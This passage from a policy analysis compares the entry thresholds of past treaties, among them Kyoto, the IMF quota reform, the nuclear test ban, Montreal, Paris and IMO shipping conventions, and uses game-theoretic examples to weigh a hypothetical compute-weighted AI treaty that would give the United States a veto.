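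Because the exchange was informal, each side was at risk in turn. From May to November 2004, the EU had signed but Russia had not ratified, and Putin had left himself a way out by saying that ratification still depended on the exact conditions. Once Russia ratified, it no longer had a veto to use as leverage for anything it had not yet received. *Russia to ratify climate protocol* (Guinnessy, 2004) reported that the EU had also hinted at visa-free travel for Russians, but this never came.

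Russia was slow to earn anything from the protocol itself. In 2005 Denmark agreed to put €20 million into two Russian power plants in return for emission credits. But Russia did not adopt rules for approving such projects until May 2007, and many buyers did not want emission rights that came from the collapse of Russian industry.

Russia also could not use the same veto again on the protocol's second period of emission limits, from 2013 to 2020, for which it took no target. That period required an amendment, which would take effect once three quarters of the parties had accepted it, regardless of their emissions.

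## What happened under other rules that let large states block?

The closest match to an American compute veto is the US veto at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble. Members with 85 percent of the votes must accept any change to the IMF's founding treaty. The United States has over 16 percent, so it can block an amendment whatever the others do, whereas Russia could block Kyoto only after another country had refused. In 2010 the members agreed to double the Fund's permanent resources and give China and other growing economies more votes. The reform took effect five years later, once the US Congress had approved it.

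### The IMF's 2010 reform

Each IMF member has a quota that determines how much it pays in and most of its voting power. In December 2010 the Board of Governors, on which every member has a seat, approved larger quotas and an amendment on how members choose the Fund's Executive Board. According to the IMF, the amendment could take effect only once three fifths of the members, holding 85 percent of the votes, had accepted it.

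Blocking the amendment therefore required more than 15 percent of the voting power. Only the United States, with about 16.7 percent, could do so alone. Japan, the next largest member, had a little over 6 percent. The quota increase needed consent only from members with 70 percent of the existing quotas, which the others could have supplied without the United States. But the governors had made the increase conditional on the amendment, so the United States could block both.

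The reform would have cost the United States very little. The Congressional Research Service's *IMF Quota and Governance Reforms* (2015), a briefing for lawmakers, put the increase in the American quota at about $57 billion, from $58.5 billion to $115.2 billion, offset by an equal cut in the American commitment to a supplementary fund, the New Arrangements to Borrow. About 6 percent of all votes would move to emerging and developing countries, but the American share slipped only to 16.5 percent, as The Jordan Times reported. The United States kept its veto, as the Congressional Research Service had told Congress it would in *IMF Reforms* (2015).

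Gulf Times' *Congress approves IMF change in favour of emerging markets* reports that some Republicans objected anyway because they thought the reform would give too much influence to countries that did not share American interests, and that others questioned whether the world needed international bailouts.

The same rule had caused much less trouble for an earlier reform. The governors approved that reform in April 2008, and Congress accepted it a little over a year later, in June 2009. It took effect on 3 March 2011, after 117 members with 85 percent of the votes had ratified it (IMF 2011). The United States had a veto then too, but the last votes needed came from other members. Congress took five years to accept the 2010 reform, so the rule alone does not explain that delay.

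Congress finally approved the 2010 reform on 18 December 2015 as part of a budget bill. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 316 votes to 113 and the Senate by 65 to 33, according to the Bretton Woods Committee (2015), an American group that supports the IMF. The bill funded the whole federal government, so these margins are poor evidence of support for the reform itself. Lawmakers attached three main conditions:

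- The Treasury had to press the IMF to abolish its "systemic exemption". Since 2010 this rule had allowed very large loans to countries whose debts might be unsustainable, if a default could damage other economies. The IMF had used it to rescue Greece.
- The American representative at the IMF had to consult Congress in advance about loans above the normal limits.
- American money for the New Arrangements to Borrow would expire in 2022 unless Congress extended it.

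None of this was a major concession. The Congressional Research Service noted that IMF staff already favoured ending the exemption. The Council on Foreign Relations' *IMF Reform Moves Forward*, whose author had supported the exemption, described its loss as a small sacrifice. The IMF's Executive Board abolished it on 20 January 2016, six days before the reform took effect. The Center for Global Development, a Washington research institute, thought the 2022 expiry date left the next administration plenty of time to secure support in Congress, and Congress renewed the money in 2020.

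Congress obtained all this mainly from its own president, who had backed the reform since 2010. It did not ask other governments to change the quotas or votes they had agreed. The gains look small for a five-year delay, which suggests that many lawmakers were reluctant to approve the reform, not holding out for a particular concession. The difference may not matter much to a government waiting for an American ratification. Reluctance might even be worse, since a reluctant legislature has no demand that other governments could meet.

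The delay mostly hurt other members. According to an IMF account, the Executive Board twice reported that it had postponed the next quota review because the last one had not yet taken effect, and the governors expressed "deep regret". Gulf Times says the delay may have helped push China to set up the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. China proposed the bank in October 2013, while the reform was stalled, but it also had other reasons for wanting one.

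### Forty-four vetoes over the nuclear test ban

Under Article XIV of the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, the treaty enters into force 180 days after all 44 states listed in its Annex 2 have ratified it. Negotiators listed the members of the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that had taken part in the talks and had nuclear power or research reactors, according to International Atomic Energy Agency tables. Bangladesh and Peru therefore got the same veto as the United States. The rule is equivalent to a share threshold of 100 percent, with each of the 44 states holding 2.3 percent.

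The treaty has not entered into force in the thirty years since it opened for signature. By 24 September 2026, 188 states had signed it and 179 had ratified it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Tonga was among the latest to ratify, as CTBTO's *Tonga ratifies CTBT, completing Treaty universalisation in Pacific region* announced, but it is not one of the 44 listed states, of which only 35 count as ratifiers.

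| Position | Listed states |
|---|---|
| Signed but not ratified | China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, United States |
| Ratified in 2000, withdrew the ratification in November 2023 | Russia |
| Not signed | India, North Korea, Pakistan |

The last listed state to ratify was Indonesia, in February 2012, according to the dates in the Conference on Facilitating the Entry into Force of the CTBT's *Draft Final Declaration and Measures to Promote the Entry into Force* (2025). Russia has since withdrawn its ratification, which reduced the number of listed ratifiers by one. Russia said it did so to "mirror" the American position, the Arms Control Association reports. It could withdraw easily because the treaty was not yet in force. Under a share threshold, too, a total close to the required figure can drop if a ratifier withdraws before the treaty takes effect.

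Johnson called Article XIV the treaty's "Achilles heel" in *Unfinished Business* (2009), her study of the negotiations. In a 2013 paper, *Options to facilitate CTBT Entry into Force*, she recalled that Russia, the United Kingdom, Pakistan and Egypt had argued hardest for the clause. Of those four, only the United Kingdom is a ratifier today.

The holdouts mostly wait for one another. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, in a vote that fell well short of the required two-thirds majority. Chinese officials assured Johnson in October 2012 that China would ratify once US ratification was certain. Most of the people she spoke to in India a few months later saw no point in reopening the debate until both the United States and China had ratified. Pakistan had made its signature conditional on India's. A successful Senate vote could therefore have led to several other ratifications, but it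 could not have guaranteed them. Johnson also suspected that Israel, Egypt and Iran had linkages of their own.

Beijing had seriously considered ratifying first, according to Johnson's Chinese contacts. It decided against this because American opponents might have accepted the gesture and given nothing in return, and China would have lost its leverage. The Chinese thought Russia had made that mistake in 2000. When several states have vetoes, an early ratifier gives up its own veto without bringing the treaty into force. A compute threshold above 90 percent would put the United States and China in this position.

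Few of the holdouts have said what they want in return for joining the test ban. Some of Johnson's Indian contacts expected Pakistan to hold out for political or economic benefits from the United States even after India had joined. In the United States, as with the IMF, the bargaining was domestic. The Obama administration reportedly promised $85 billion for the American nuclear laboratories and related programmes to win Senate votes for New START, a 2010 nuclear arms treaty with Russia. Johnson doubted that more money could win votes for the test ban as well, because the laboratories had just received so much.

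India's case also suggests that naming a state can make it less willing to join. India voted against the treaty in 1996 and tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. The Strategist's *Powerful nuclear norms trump tinkering with treaties* argues that the entry clause hardened India's approach to nuclear issues, and that the other states should have brought the treaty into force without India and let it join later. The argument is plausible, but India had military reasons to test regardless of the clause. Even without India, the treaty would still have needed ratification by the United States, China and others on the list.

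The treaty has still had some effect. Its monitoring network operates, and North Korea is the only country to have tested a nuclear device this century. But the treaty can't provide on-site inspections until it is in force, and governments could use them now because the United States has accused China and Russia of very small secret tests, which both deny. Late in 2025, Washington and Moscow each threatened to resume testing (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*). Neither is known to have done so.

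In September 2026 Daryl Kimball, the director of the Arms Control Association, said that progress with the nine holdouts had "ground to a halt", in remarks published as *The CTBT at 30* (2026). Two weeks later, Russia's foreign ministry mainly blamed the United States, though Russia had itself withdrawn its ratification, according to *俄外交部：因美国等一些国家立场，《全面禁止核试验条约》生效前景不明* (2026) from the state news agency Sputnik. Because each of the nine states can block the treaty alone, each can blame the other eight.

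### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, especially the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Article 16 required ratification by eleven states that together accounted for at least two thirds of estimated world consumption of these chemicals in 1986. The protocol could enter into force on 1 January 1989 at the earliest.

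The United States and the European Community each consumed a little under 30 percent of the total, Japan about 11 percent and the Soviet Union about 10 percent. A veto required more than 33.3 percent, so no party had one. But if either of the two largest consumers had refused to ratify, further refusals totaling more than about 4 percent would have blocked the treaty. The other large consumer, Japan and the Soviet Union would then each have had a conditional veto.

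The American delegation had asked for a much higher threshold, about 90 percent, because its industry did not want to cut back while foreign competitors stayed outside. At that level, any state with more than 10 percent could have blocked the protocol. Japan would have had a veto along with the United States and the Community, and the Soviet Union would have been close to having one. Other delegations resisted for this reason, and the negotiators compromised on two thirds.

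The largest consumers did not use their position to delay the protocol. Mexico ratified first, and the United States second, in April 1988. Japan and the Soviet Union followed that autumn, and the Community and most of its members in December. The protocol took effect on 1 January 1989, the earliest date its terms allowed, with ratifiers that accounted for about 82 percent of consumption.

States that wanted concessions won them before the protocol opened for signature, when any government could still refuse to agree. The Soviet Union won a clause that let it count factories already under construction towards its permitted production, and the Community won the right to meet its consumption limits jointly instead of country by country. The protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, so a state that delayed ratification risked losing suppliers and customers. Because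 both of the largest consumers wanted the treaty by 1988, its quick entry into force is weak evidence of how a two-thirds threshold would work when a large consumer is reluctant.

### The Paris Agreement

Governments adopted the Paris Agreement on 12 December 2015. It could enter into force only after 55 parties with at least 55 percent of global greenhouse gas emissions had joined. Kyoto had used the same two numbers but counted only the emissions of industrialised countries. Including all countries spread the weight more widely. China had 20.1 percent, the United States 17.9, the European Union about 12, Russia 7.5 and India 4.1.

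A veto again required more than 45 percent, so even China and the United States together, with 38 percent, could not have blocked the agreement. If the United States alone had refused, the allowance would have been 27 points. No other party had a share that large, so nobody would have gained the conditional veto that Russia had under Kyoto. Russia would have had that veto again only if China had also refused, which would have cut the allowance to 7 points, just below Russia's share.

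The weights were rough because each party's share came from the latest emissions figures it had reported to the UN. China's share was based on its 2005 emissions and India's on its 2000 emissions. No state had a share close to large enough for a veto, so states had little reason to dispute the weights.

China and the United States ratified the Paris Agreement together on 3 September 2016. India followed on 2 October, and the EU, seven of its member states, Canada and others on 5 October. These ratifications brought the total past 55 percent of global emissions, and the agreement entered into force on 4 November, less than eleven months after its adoption.

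India tried to use its ratification of the Paris Agreement as leverage to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members control trade in nuclear technology. After it failed to gain admission in June 2016, its foreign ministry said that an early decision in India's favour would have allowed it to move forward on the agreement. India had no veto, however, because other states could easily make up its 4.1 percent of global emissions. It ratified three months later, still not a member of the group.

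Factors other than the rule also helped the agreement enter into force quickly. Each country could choose its own emissions target, and President Barack Obama could join without a vote in the Senate. Governments also wanted the agreement in force before the American election that November. The United States has since left twice, most recently in January 2026, and the agreement stayed in force each time.

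### Ship tonnage and flag states

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, weights states by the tonnage of the merchant ships registered under their flags. Many owners, wherever they are based, register their ships in countries with low taxes and light administration. In 2023 Panama and Liberia each had about 16 percent of world tonnage and the Marshall Islands about 13 percent, while the United States had less than 1 percent. Counting compute by location would similarly give weight to the states that host it rather than the states where its owners are based.

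IMO conventions set low thresholds for entry into force, so no flag state has a veto. The 2004 convention on ballast water, which ships carry for stability and which can spread invasive species, needed ratification by 30 states with 35 percent of the world's merchant shipping tonnage. The 2009 Hong Kong Convention on ship recycling needed 15 states with 40 percent of tonnage and a minimum combined recycling capacity. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands together could not have blocked either convention.

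Both conventions took far longer than the IMF reform. By the end of 2013, states with about 30 percent of tonnage had joined the ballast water convention, and Panama could have brought it into force by itself. Panama did not join until October 2016, after Finland, with a tiny fleet, had already carried the total over the required 35 percent. The convention took effect in September 2017. The Hong Kong Convention met its entry conditions on 26 June 2023, when Liberia supplied the missing tonnage and Bangladesh the missing recycling capacity. It entered into force two years later, sixteen years after its adoption.

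In these cases the large registries delayed entry because too few other states joined. Liberia was pivotal in 2023, although the Marshall Islands could have supplied enough tonnage in its place. The demands came mostly from shipowners, who complained that ballast water treatment equipment was expensive and unreliable and wanted better tests and more time to install it. The IMO relaxed the installation schedule in 2013 and later revised the testing rules, so demands could succeed without a veto, as in the Kyoto talks at Bonn.

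The required number of states, rather than their share of tonnage, can be the obstacle to a treaty's entry into force. The IMO's 1997 rules on air pollution from ships, Annex VI of its pollution convention MARPOL, needed 15 states with 50 percent of tonnage. Samoa became the fifteenth state to join in May 2004, when the total was already over 54 percent. Samoa's fleet was negligible, and any other state that had not yet joined could have met the requirement in its place.

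### The dispute over shipping emissions, 2025–2026

The IMO now changes existing rules by tacit acceptance because ratification has been slow. In 2025 and 2026 that method became part of a dispute over the Net-Zero Framework, a plan to make ships use cleaner fuel or pay for their emissions. The framework would amend Annex VI, which has 108 parties.

Two thirds of the parties present and voting must first adopt an amendment to MARPOL. Under tacit acceptance, as the IMO explains, the amendment counts as accepted after at least ten months unless a third of the parties, or parties with half of the world's tonnage, object. It enters into force six months later. Under explicit acceptance, MARPOL's alternative procedure, two thirds of the parties, together holding at least half of the world's tonnage, must declare that they accept the amendment.

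| | Tacit acceptance | Explicit acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| A party that does nothing | counts as accepting | counts as not accepting |
| Blocked by number if | 36 parties object | 37 parties do not accept |
| Blocked by tonnage if | objectors have 50 percent or more | acceptors have less than 50 percent |

Opponents can block a tacit amendment only if 36 governments formally object, because silence counts as acceptance. An explicit amendment stays blocked while 37 governments have yet to accept it, even if none of them objects, and the IMO's record suggests that opponents could expect this to last for years.

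At a special session in October 2025, the United States and Saudi Arabia proposed the explicit procedure, according to Riviera's *International community falls short of adopting landmark rules to cut shipping emissions*. Some states argued that a payment scheme went beyond the normal scope of MARPOL. The draft contained fixed dates, with the first monitoring year starting on 1 January 2028. Under explicit acceptance, some of those dates might have passed before the amendment took effect, if it ever did, according to *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025) by BIMCO, a large shipowners' association.

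The session never voted on the procedure. Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn for a year, and the motion passed by 57 votes to 49, according to DNV's *Decision on the IMO Net-Zero Framework delayed for one year*. The same committee had approved the draft by 63 votes to 16 in April 2025, but the United States had since campaigned hard against it. *Impacts of postponed IMO vote on global carbon pricing rules on shipping*, by the law firm King & Spalding, notes that three American cabinet secretaries outlined possible measures against countries that supported the framework. Japan and South Korea, which had backed the draft in April, abstained, and China and India voted to postpone, according to CIMAC's *Extraordinary IMO MEPC meeting fails to adopt Net Zero Framework*.

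An adjournment needs only a simple majority, so the vote does not show how many states would have rejected the framework itself. But if the 49 had voted for adoption and the 57 against, support would have been 46 percent of the votes cast, far below two thirds.

The framework seemed to recover in early September 2026, when it came through a round of talks largely intact despite pressure from the United States and several oil producers (Schuler, *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks*, 2026). By the end of November its prospects were worse. A working group had ended without an agreed text, and several delegations now argued that Annex VI could not include mandatory payments (Ship & Bunker, *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85*, 2026).

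The committee met in London from 30 November to 4 December and again did not vote on adoption. It agreed instead on an outline for a new legal text, which governments will negotiate in April 2027. Gao (2026), in *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*, reports that the rules would now enter into force in 2029, two years later than planned, and that ships would have to comply from 2030. The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to force a vote, arguing that a divided membership would make the later work harder.

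The opponents have won changes to the text as well as delay. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) compares the outline with the 2025 draft. The outline replaces two levels of emission targets with one, at least at first, and reopens the figures to negotiation. Ships that miss their target could invest in clean shipping projects and earn a return instead of paying into an international fund, as a group including Saudi Arabia and Iraq had suggested. The United States has not secured the purely voluntary reward scheme it proposed. Tonga has warned that the text may only postpone the main disagreements.

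The United States and Saudi Arabia had very little tonnage and no veto, but they persuaded enough governments to delay the amendment's adoption, which required two thirds of the votes. Even a well-designed entry threshold would not have prevented the delay, because the amendment never reached the stage where tonnage counts.

### The largest shares compared

At the IMF, the American share exceeded 1 minus the threshold by less than 2 points, which was enough to hold up a reform for years. At a compute threshold of 67 percent, the margin would be 39 points. Treaties can also be slow to take effect when no state has a veto. The ballast water and recycling conventions had the lowest share thresholds, but they took longer to take effect than any other treaty here that has done so.

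| Rule | Threshold (percent) | 1 minus threshold | Largest share (percent) | Can one state block? | Time from adoption to effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMF amendment, 2010 | 85 | 15 | United States, 16.7 | yes, the United States | 5 years 1 month |
| Nuclear test ban, 1996 | 100 of the listed states | 0 | 2.3 each | yes, any of the 44 | not in force after 30 years |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 66.7 | 33.3 | United States, just under 30 | no | 15 months |
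| Paris Agreement, 2015 | 55 | 45 | China, 20.1 | no | 11 months |
| MARPOL Annex VI, 1997 | 50 | 50 | Panama, about 20 | no | 7 years 8 months |
| Ballast water, 2004 | 35 | 65 | Panama, about 18 | no | 13 years 7 months |
| Ship recycling, 2009 | 40 | 60 | Liberia and Panama, about 16 each | no | 16 years 1 month |
| Net-Zero Framework, explicit acceptance | 50 | 50 | Liberia and Panama, about 16 each | no | not adopted |
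| AI compute, hypothetical | 67 | 33 | United States, 72 | yes, the United States | – |

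## Why would states agree to a rule that lets one of them block?

States accept demanding entry thresholds because a government has more reason to join a treaty that would fail without it. If the treaty can start anyway, the government may do better by staying out and benefiting from everyone else's restraint. But a state whose ratification is essential may insist on concessions before ratifying, or never ratify. Whether to take that risk in a compute-weighted AI treaty depends largely on what the other states could achieve without the United States.

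### How a threshold discourages free-riding

Economists worked out the theory for environmental treaties. When some countries cut pollution, all of them benefit, so each would rather free-ride, leaving the cost to the others. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the standard models, only two or three countries join an agreement unless they have some further incentive. The remedies it lists include ratification thresholds, payments between countries, punishments and links to other issues.

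A simple game shows how a threshold helps. The numbers come from an experiment by McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund (2011), in *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*. Suppose that six identical states each decide whether to comply with a treaty. Compliance costs a state 10 units and gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 4.5. A state that complies alone loses 5.5. If all six comply, each receives 27 for its 10 and gains 17. In general, with n states, a cost c and a benefit b to each state, the problem arises when

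b < c < nb.

If the treaty binds each state as soon as it ratifies, no state joins. Even when the other five comply, the sixth gains 17 by joining and 22.5 by staying out. But if the treaty takes effect only once all six have ratified, a state that refuses gains nothing, because its refusal also releases the other five. *The Making of International Environmental Agreements* (2005) therefore describes ratification under a threshold as a conditional commitment.

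A lower threshold also works, as long as the ratifiers' benefits cover their costs, which takes at least three states (c/b = 2.2). No more states join than the threshold requires, because an extra state would incur a cost of 10 for a benefit of 4.5.

| States required | Gain of each ratifier | Gain of each outsider | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1, so nobody ratifies | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 13.5 | 51 |
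| 4 | 8 | 18 | 68 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 22.5 | 85 |
| 6 | 17 | – | 102 |

Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2009), in *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, asked why countries that want to free-ride would bind themselves with such a rule. In the 2003 version of their model, countries first set the threshold, then decide whether to sign, and finally choose their policies. Even countries that do not intend to sign may agree to a threshold, because it keeps together a group whose efforts benefit them. In the table, an outsider gains 13.5 at a threshold of three and nothing without a threshold. A government that doesn't yet know whether it will be inside or outside the treaty does best with a threshold of six, which has the highest total gain.

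Thresholds also help governments that are willing to comply but doubt that others will, because a state can ratify early without the risk of having to comply alone. *Reaching for the Threshold* (2025) presents thresholds as an answer to this uncertainty.

Black, Levi and de Meza (1993), in *Creating a Good Atmosphere*, studied minimum participation in a treaty against global warming. They found that the best threshold changes fairly little with circumstances, and that a large number of countries may improve the prospects for a treaty. The second result gives little reason for optimism about a compute threshold, because adding a hundred states without large data centres would leave the American share of compute at 72 percent.

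An entry threshold discourages free-riding only until the treaty takes effect. After that, a member can free-ride by withdrawing if the treaty stays in force without it. Grabisch and colleagues point out that Canada left the Kyoto Protocol and the United States left the Paris Agreement. In their model, charging a country for leaving can produce a larger stable group.

### When one state holds most of the compute

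The case for a threshold changes when states are unequal. In the five-player example, the United States has 72 percent of compute, China has 10 percent and three blocs have 6 percent each. Suppose that each percentage point of compute the treaty covers is worth 1 unit to every player and costs its owner 1.25 units. Compliance then costs the United States 90 units, China 12.5 and each bloc 7.5. As in the game with six states, no player would comply alone, but every player would gain if all complied.

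| Ratifiers | Compute covered (percent) | US gain | China's gain | Gain of a bloc that ratifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 72 | −18 | 72 | – |
| United States and China | 82 | −8 | 69.5 | – |
| United States, China and two blocs | 94 | 4 | 81.5 | 86.5 |
| All five | 100 | 10 | 87.5 | 92.5 |
| All except the United States | 28 | 28 | 15.5 | 20.5 |

If the threshold is 28 percent, the other four states can bring the treaty into force without the United States, which then gains 28 by staying out and 10 by joining. At any higher threshold, the treaty cannot take effect without the United States. It would gain nothing by refusing, so it prefers to join a treaty that covers everyone. The veto therefore gives the United States a reason to ratify.

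A threshold of 67 percent does not do the same for the others, because the treaty takes effect without them once the United States ratifies. China would have to give up 12.5 to gain another 10. The United States would expect to comply alone and lose 18, so it would refuse to ratify. At 80 percent, it would still lose 6 if two blocs joined it, or 8 if China did. It gains only if the ratifiers hold more than 90 percent of the compute, and a threshold above that level gives China a veto too. In this example, the usual two-thirds majority gives the United States a veto but does not solve the free-rider problem.

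The United States could get around this by waiting, since a state with a veto can in effect apply a higher threshold than the one in the treaty. With a 67 percent threshold, it could hold off until China and at least two of the blocs had ratified. They would have a reason to go first if they believed the United States would follow.

These numbers may explain why a large state might ask for a high threshold, as the United States did in the Montreal Protocol talks. Kesternich (2016), in *Minimum Participation Rules in International Environmental Agreements*, surveyed delegates to the climate negotiations. Those from small countries with little bargaining power tended to favour large membership requirements, while those from industrialised countries favoured a small club of the largest emitters. Delegates from countries in transition wanted emission thresholds low enough for a treaty to take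 effect without them.

Influence over the rule can also lead to a threshold that is too low. Weikard, Wangler and Freytag (2014), in *Minimum Participation Rules with Heterogeneous Countries*, found that requiring every country to join would be efficient, but that a country with bargaining power may secure a rule that lets it free-ride. In the example, the United States would do best with a threshold of 28 percent, staying out while the other four countries join. The total gain for all five would then be 105 instead of 375.

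A more basic limit of the theory is that a threshold can't make a state prefer the whole treaty to no treaty, even when it leaves the state only those two choices. Hoel (1992), in *International Environment Conventions*, observed that a country that would lose nothing if an agreement broke down has no incentive to join it.

This limit matters most for the largest holder, because it bears most of the cost. A threshold can change the United States' decision only if compliance costs between 1 and 1.39 units per percentage point. Below 1 unit, the United States would comply without a treaty, and above 1.39 (100/72), it would be better off with no treaty. For a bloc with 6 percent, the upper limit is 16.7 units. A rule that easily brings in small states may therefore have no effect on the United States unless the others pay part of its costs.

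The example also leaves out rivalry. It assumes that everyone benefits equally from restraint, but China might lose far more than 12.5 if it limited its AI development and the United States did not. Rivalry makes a partial treaty less attractive than it appears in the table and gives each country another reason to insist that the other ratify.

### Experiments with a vote on the threshold

McEvoy and colleagues tested the theory on 72 people in groups of six. Each group played 20 rounds of the game. Members first voted on how many had to join, and could change their votes as they watched the others'. The most popular number became the threshold. Members then decided one by one whether to join, knowing how many had already joined or refused.

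In half of the groups, every contribution brought a benefit, so the best result required all six members to join. In the other half, contributions after the third added nothing, so the best result was for three to join and three to free-ride. Some groups had equal payoffs, while in others half the members received 5 per contribution and half received 4. This inequality did not significantly affect how often a coalition formed.

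| Result (percent) | Best result requires all six | Best result requires three |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which the group chose the best threshold | 72 | 49 |
| Rounds in which a coalition of any size formed | 85 | 47.5 |
| Success rate once the group had chosen the best threshold | 95 | 47.5 |
| Earnings as a share of the maximum | 87.5 | 68.7 |
| Share of the possible gain from cooperation | 80 | 32 |

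The last row subtracts what the players would have earned without any cooperation, and shows a much wider gap than the earnings do.

When three members were enough, people often blocked the coalition on purpose. In 18 of the 31 rounds where a threshold of three failed, the person whose refusal blocked the coalition had voted for that threshold. McEvoy and colleagues explain this by a dislike of inequality. A member of a coalition of three ended the round with 13.5 units and a free-rider with 23.5, and some people preferred the 10 units that everybody got if the coalition failed. In these groups a threshold of six succeeded more often, in 22 of 31 rounds, although the three unnecessary contributions wasted 30 of the 51 units the group could have gained.

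*Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015) also concludes that concerns about fairness can hinder agreements whose rules leave room for free-riders. It fits this pattern that the US Senate voted in 1997 against any climate treaty without commitments for developing countries. A compute threshold of 80 percent would let China stay outside while the United States complied, and American legislators might refuse to ratify the treaty for that reason alone.

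McEvoy and colleagues compare their 87.5 percent with 22, 58 and 60.5 percent in three earlier experiments without a threshold. The comparison is rough. Players in their experiment would have earned 37 percent of the maximum without any cooperation, so the study that found 22 percent must have used different payoffs or a different measure.

The experiment also differs from a compute treaty because its players had similar weight and could not pay each other or change the terms, so a player whose consent the group needed could only accept or refuse. The results are good evidence that a threshold can discourage free-riding, but they can't show how often a necessary state would hold out for concessions.

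### The risk that a willing state fails to ratify

Negotiators often sign a treaty without knowing whether their legislatures will approve it, so a higher threshold has a drawback even if nobody tries to exploit it. Kohnz (2006) explains in *Ratification quotas in international agreements* that a higher threshold lowers emissions if the treaty takes effect but raises the risk that it never does.

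Köke and Lange (2013), in *Negotiating Environmental Agreements under Ratification Uncertainty*, modelled the choice of threshold for identical countries. The best threshold maximises the expected number of ratifiers, which is the number required multiplied by the chance of reaching it. If the same events sway every legislature, the treaty should require every country to ratify, since either all of them will or none will. If each country decides independently, a lower threshold can be better.

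A similar calculation for the five-player example shows that the risk of failure rises sharply when every player must ratify. Suppose that each player has an 80 percent chance of ratifying, whatever the others do. With a threshold of 67 percent, the treaty has an 80 percent chance of entering into force, because only the American decision matters. The chance is 78 percent at a threshold of 80 percent and 72 percent at 85, but only 33 percent at 95, where all five must ratify. Raising the threshold from 67 to 80 percent therefore adds almost no risk if the players decide independently. If one event, such as a serious AI accident, led all five governments to make the same decision, the chance would be 80 percent at every threshold.

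This calculation holds each player's willingness to ratify fixed. In Köke and Lange's model, a higher threshold also makes each country more willing to ratify, because it can expect more from the others in return. Their paper *Negotiating environmental agreements under ratification constraints* (2017) finds that the best level of commitment does not simply fall as ratification becomes more uncertain. According to the 2013 draft, negotiators should weaken the commitments to win more votes when uncertainty is moderate, but return to the text they wanted when uncertainty is very large, because weakening it then helps very little.

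The model also predicts that no country ratifies once the threshold is certain to be met. Real treaties don't follow that pattern. The Montreal Protocol, for example, entered into force with well over the share it needed. Trade restrictions, reputation or a wish to comply can lead states to join even when their ratification isn't needed, so these models probably overstate how much a treaty needs a high threshold.

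### What a necessary state can charge

A rule that makes everyone worse off if one state refuses also lets that state demand something in return for ratifying. Suppose that a treaty would bring a joint gain of 100 units after subtracting what each state gives up. A group of willing states negotiates as one player, and one more state must ratify. If the two sides fail to agree, neither gets anything. In the simplest bargaining models, they split the gain equally, with 50 for the necessary state and 50 for the whole group. The necessary state's size does not affect the split, so a bloc with 6 percent of compute can ask for the same half as the United States once other states' refusals have made the bloc necessary.

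The result changes if either of two states could complete the treaty. The Shapley–Shubik index gives each player's expected share of the gain as the fraction of arrival orders in which that player completes the treaty. The group and the two candidates can arrive in six orders. The group completes the treaty in the four orders where it arrives after at least one candidate. Each candidate completes it in only one, when it arrives second, after the group.

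| Who must ratify besides the willing group | Group's share | Share of each further state |
|---|---|---|
| One particular state | 50 | 50 |
| Either of two states | 66.7 | 16.7 |
| Any one of three states | 75 | 8.3 |
| Two particular states | 33.3 | 33.3 |

A second candidate reduces what the first can expect from 50 to 16.7. The first may get even less if the two bid against each other, because each would undercut the other to avoid being left out, until neither received more than its costs. The American withdrawal from Kyoto strengthened Russia's position by removing its rival candidate.

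The last row applies to a compute threshold just above 90 percent, if the three blocs are the willing group. The United States and China could each claim a third of the gain, and the blocs would share the remaining third. Each additional veto state reduces the share that the willing states keep.

An equal split assumes that both sides can wait equally long. McLean and Stone, drawing on work by the political scientist James Fearon, note that countries that care most about the distant future have the strongest reason to hold out for better terms on climate change. With AI, concern about the future could instead weaken a government's bargaining position, because governments that expect dangerous systems within a few years need an agreement quickly. A less worried state whose ratification is required could use their haste to obtain more than half.

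It also assumes that each side knows what the other would accept. Cope and Morrow, in *The Limits of Information Revelation in Multilateral Negotiations*, argue that governments will reveal which trade-offs they prefer but not the minimum they need in order to ratify. Other negotiators therefore cannot always tell whether a government needs a concession or would merely like it. They may make concessions to a state that would have ratified anyway, or refuse one that a state did need and lose the treaty.

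A state that can block a treaty may demand weaker terms instead of a payment. Böhringer and Vogt estimated that Kyoto's original limits, without trade in emission rights, would have cut global emissions by 9.6 percent in 2010 if the United States had taken part. With the forest credits and unrestricted trade that other governments won in 2001, the cut would have been only 4.4 percent. Assuming a 50–50 split of a fixed gain leaves out this loss, because exempting a necessary state from part of a treaty can shrink the joint gain.

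### Would the United States have a veto without the rule?

Defenders of a compute threshold can argue that it would only formalize a veto the United States already has because of how compute is distributed. An agreement on frontier AI without the United States would leave out 72 percent of the world's AI compute, so the other states would have to seek American consent under any rule.

The five-player example gives a rough measure of how much the formal veto adds to American bargaining power. If all five comply, they gain 375 units together. With the veto, an American refusal leaves everybody with nothing, so an equal split gives the United States and the other four 187.5 each. Without the veto, the other four could go ahead and gain 77 between them, while the United States gained 28 by free-riding. American ratification would then add 270 to the joint gain, and splitting that equally brings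 the United States to 163 and the others to 212. The veto is therefore worth 24.5 units to the United States, less than 7 percent of the total, and most of its bargaining power comes from its compute.

But the difference is this small only if the two sides reach an agreement. If the United States refuses for good, the other four gain 77 without a formal threshold and nothing with one. They could negotiate a second treaty with a different rule, but that would take time. The ratifiers of the nuclear test ban are still waiting for its on-site inspections, which can't begin until the treaty enters into force.

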